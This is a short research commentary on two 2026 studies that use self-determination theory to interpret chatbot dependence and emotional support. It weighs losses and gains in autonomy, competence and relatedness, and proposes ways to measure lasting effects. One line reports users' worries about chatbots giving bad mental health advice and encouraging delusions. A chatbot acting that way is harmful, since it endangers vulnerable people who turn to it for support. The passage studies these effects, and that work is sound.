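Two studies from 2026 use self-determination theory to interpret what people say about chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Participants associated dependence with constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing tasks over to the chatbot. They also described losing abilities and feeling inadequate as a result.

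Milton and colleagues conclude that dependence can frustrate all three needs. Handing over decisions reduces autonomy, losing skills reduces competence, and turning to a chatbot for emotional reasons may point to problems with relatedness. This is a reasonable interpretation of people's accounts, but they can't establish that chatbots caused the losses, because someone who already felt incompetent might rely on a chatbot more.

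In the study, however, people who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities (a median of 5 out of 5, against 4). They may have been using chatbots to gain competence but losing it as a result. If so, a reward model trained on their choices would rate the help highly without accounting for the competence they lost.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) gives a more mixed account, based on Reddit discussions. People liked that a chatbot was always available, didn't judge them and asked for nothing in return. They used it for companionship, for coping with distress and for thinking about moral and religious questions. Huang and colleagues match these uses to relatedness, competence and autonomy. Many people reported that the chatbot helped, while others worried about dependency,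 bad mental health advice and chatbots that encouraged delusions.

Matching existential questions to autonomy is a stretch, because autonomy in self-determination theory means experiencing one's actions as one's own. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her church would become more autonomous if she came away clearer about what she believes, but not if she simply did what it suggested. Huang and colleagues didn't aim for results that apply to users in general, and people who discuss their chatbots on Reddit may be unusual.

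Earlier research that Milton and colleagues review is also mixed. In one 2025 study, people who spent longer using chatbots were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on them. In another, long-term users became more attached to their chatbots but largely kept up their relationships with other people.

There is evidence that chatbots can meet some people's needs and frustrate others', but little to show which effect is more common or lasts longer. For competence, Laukkonen and colleagues propose a measure that could help, which counts a system as successful if it helps someone finish a task and also builds their skills to do it alone later. Researchers could check this by taking the chatbot away and giving the person a new problem. A similar check might work for relatedness. Some of the people in Huang and colleagues' study used a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations, and a researcher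 could ask them a month later whether they had had those conversations with the person concerned.
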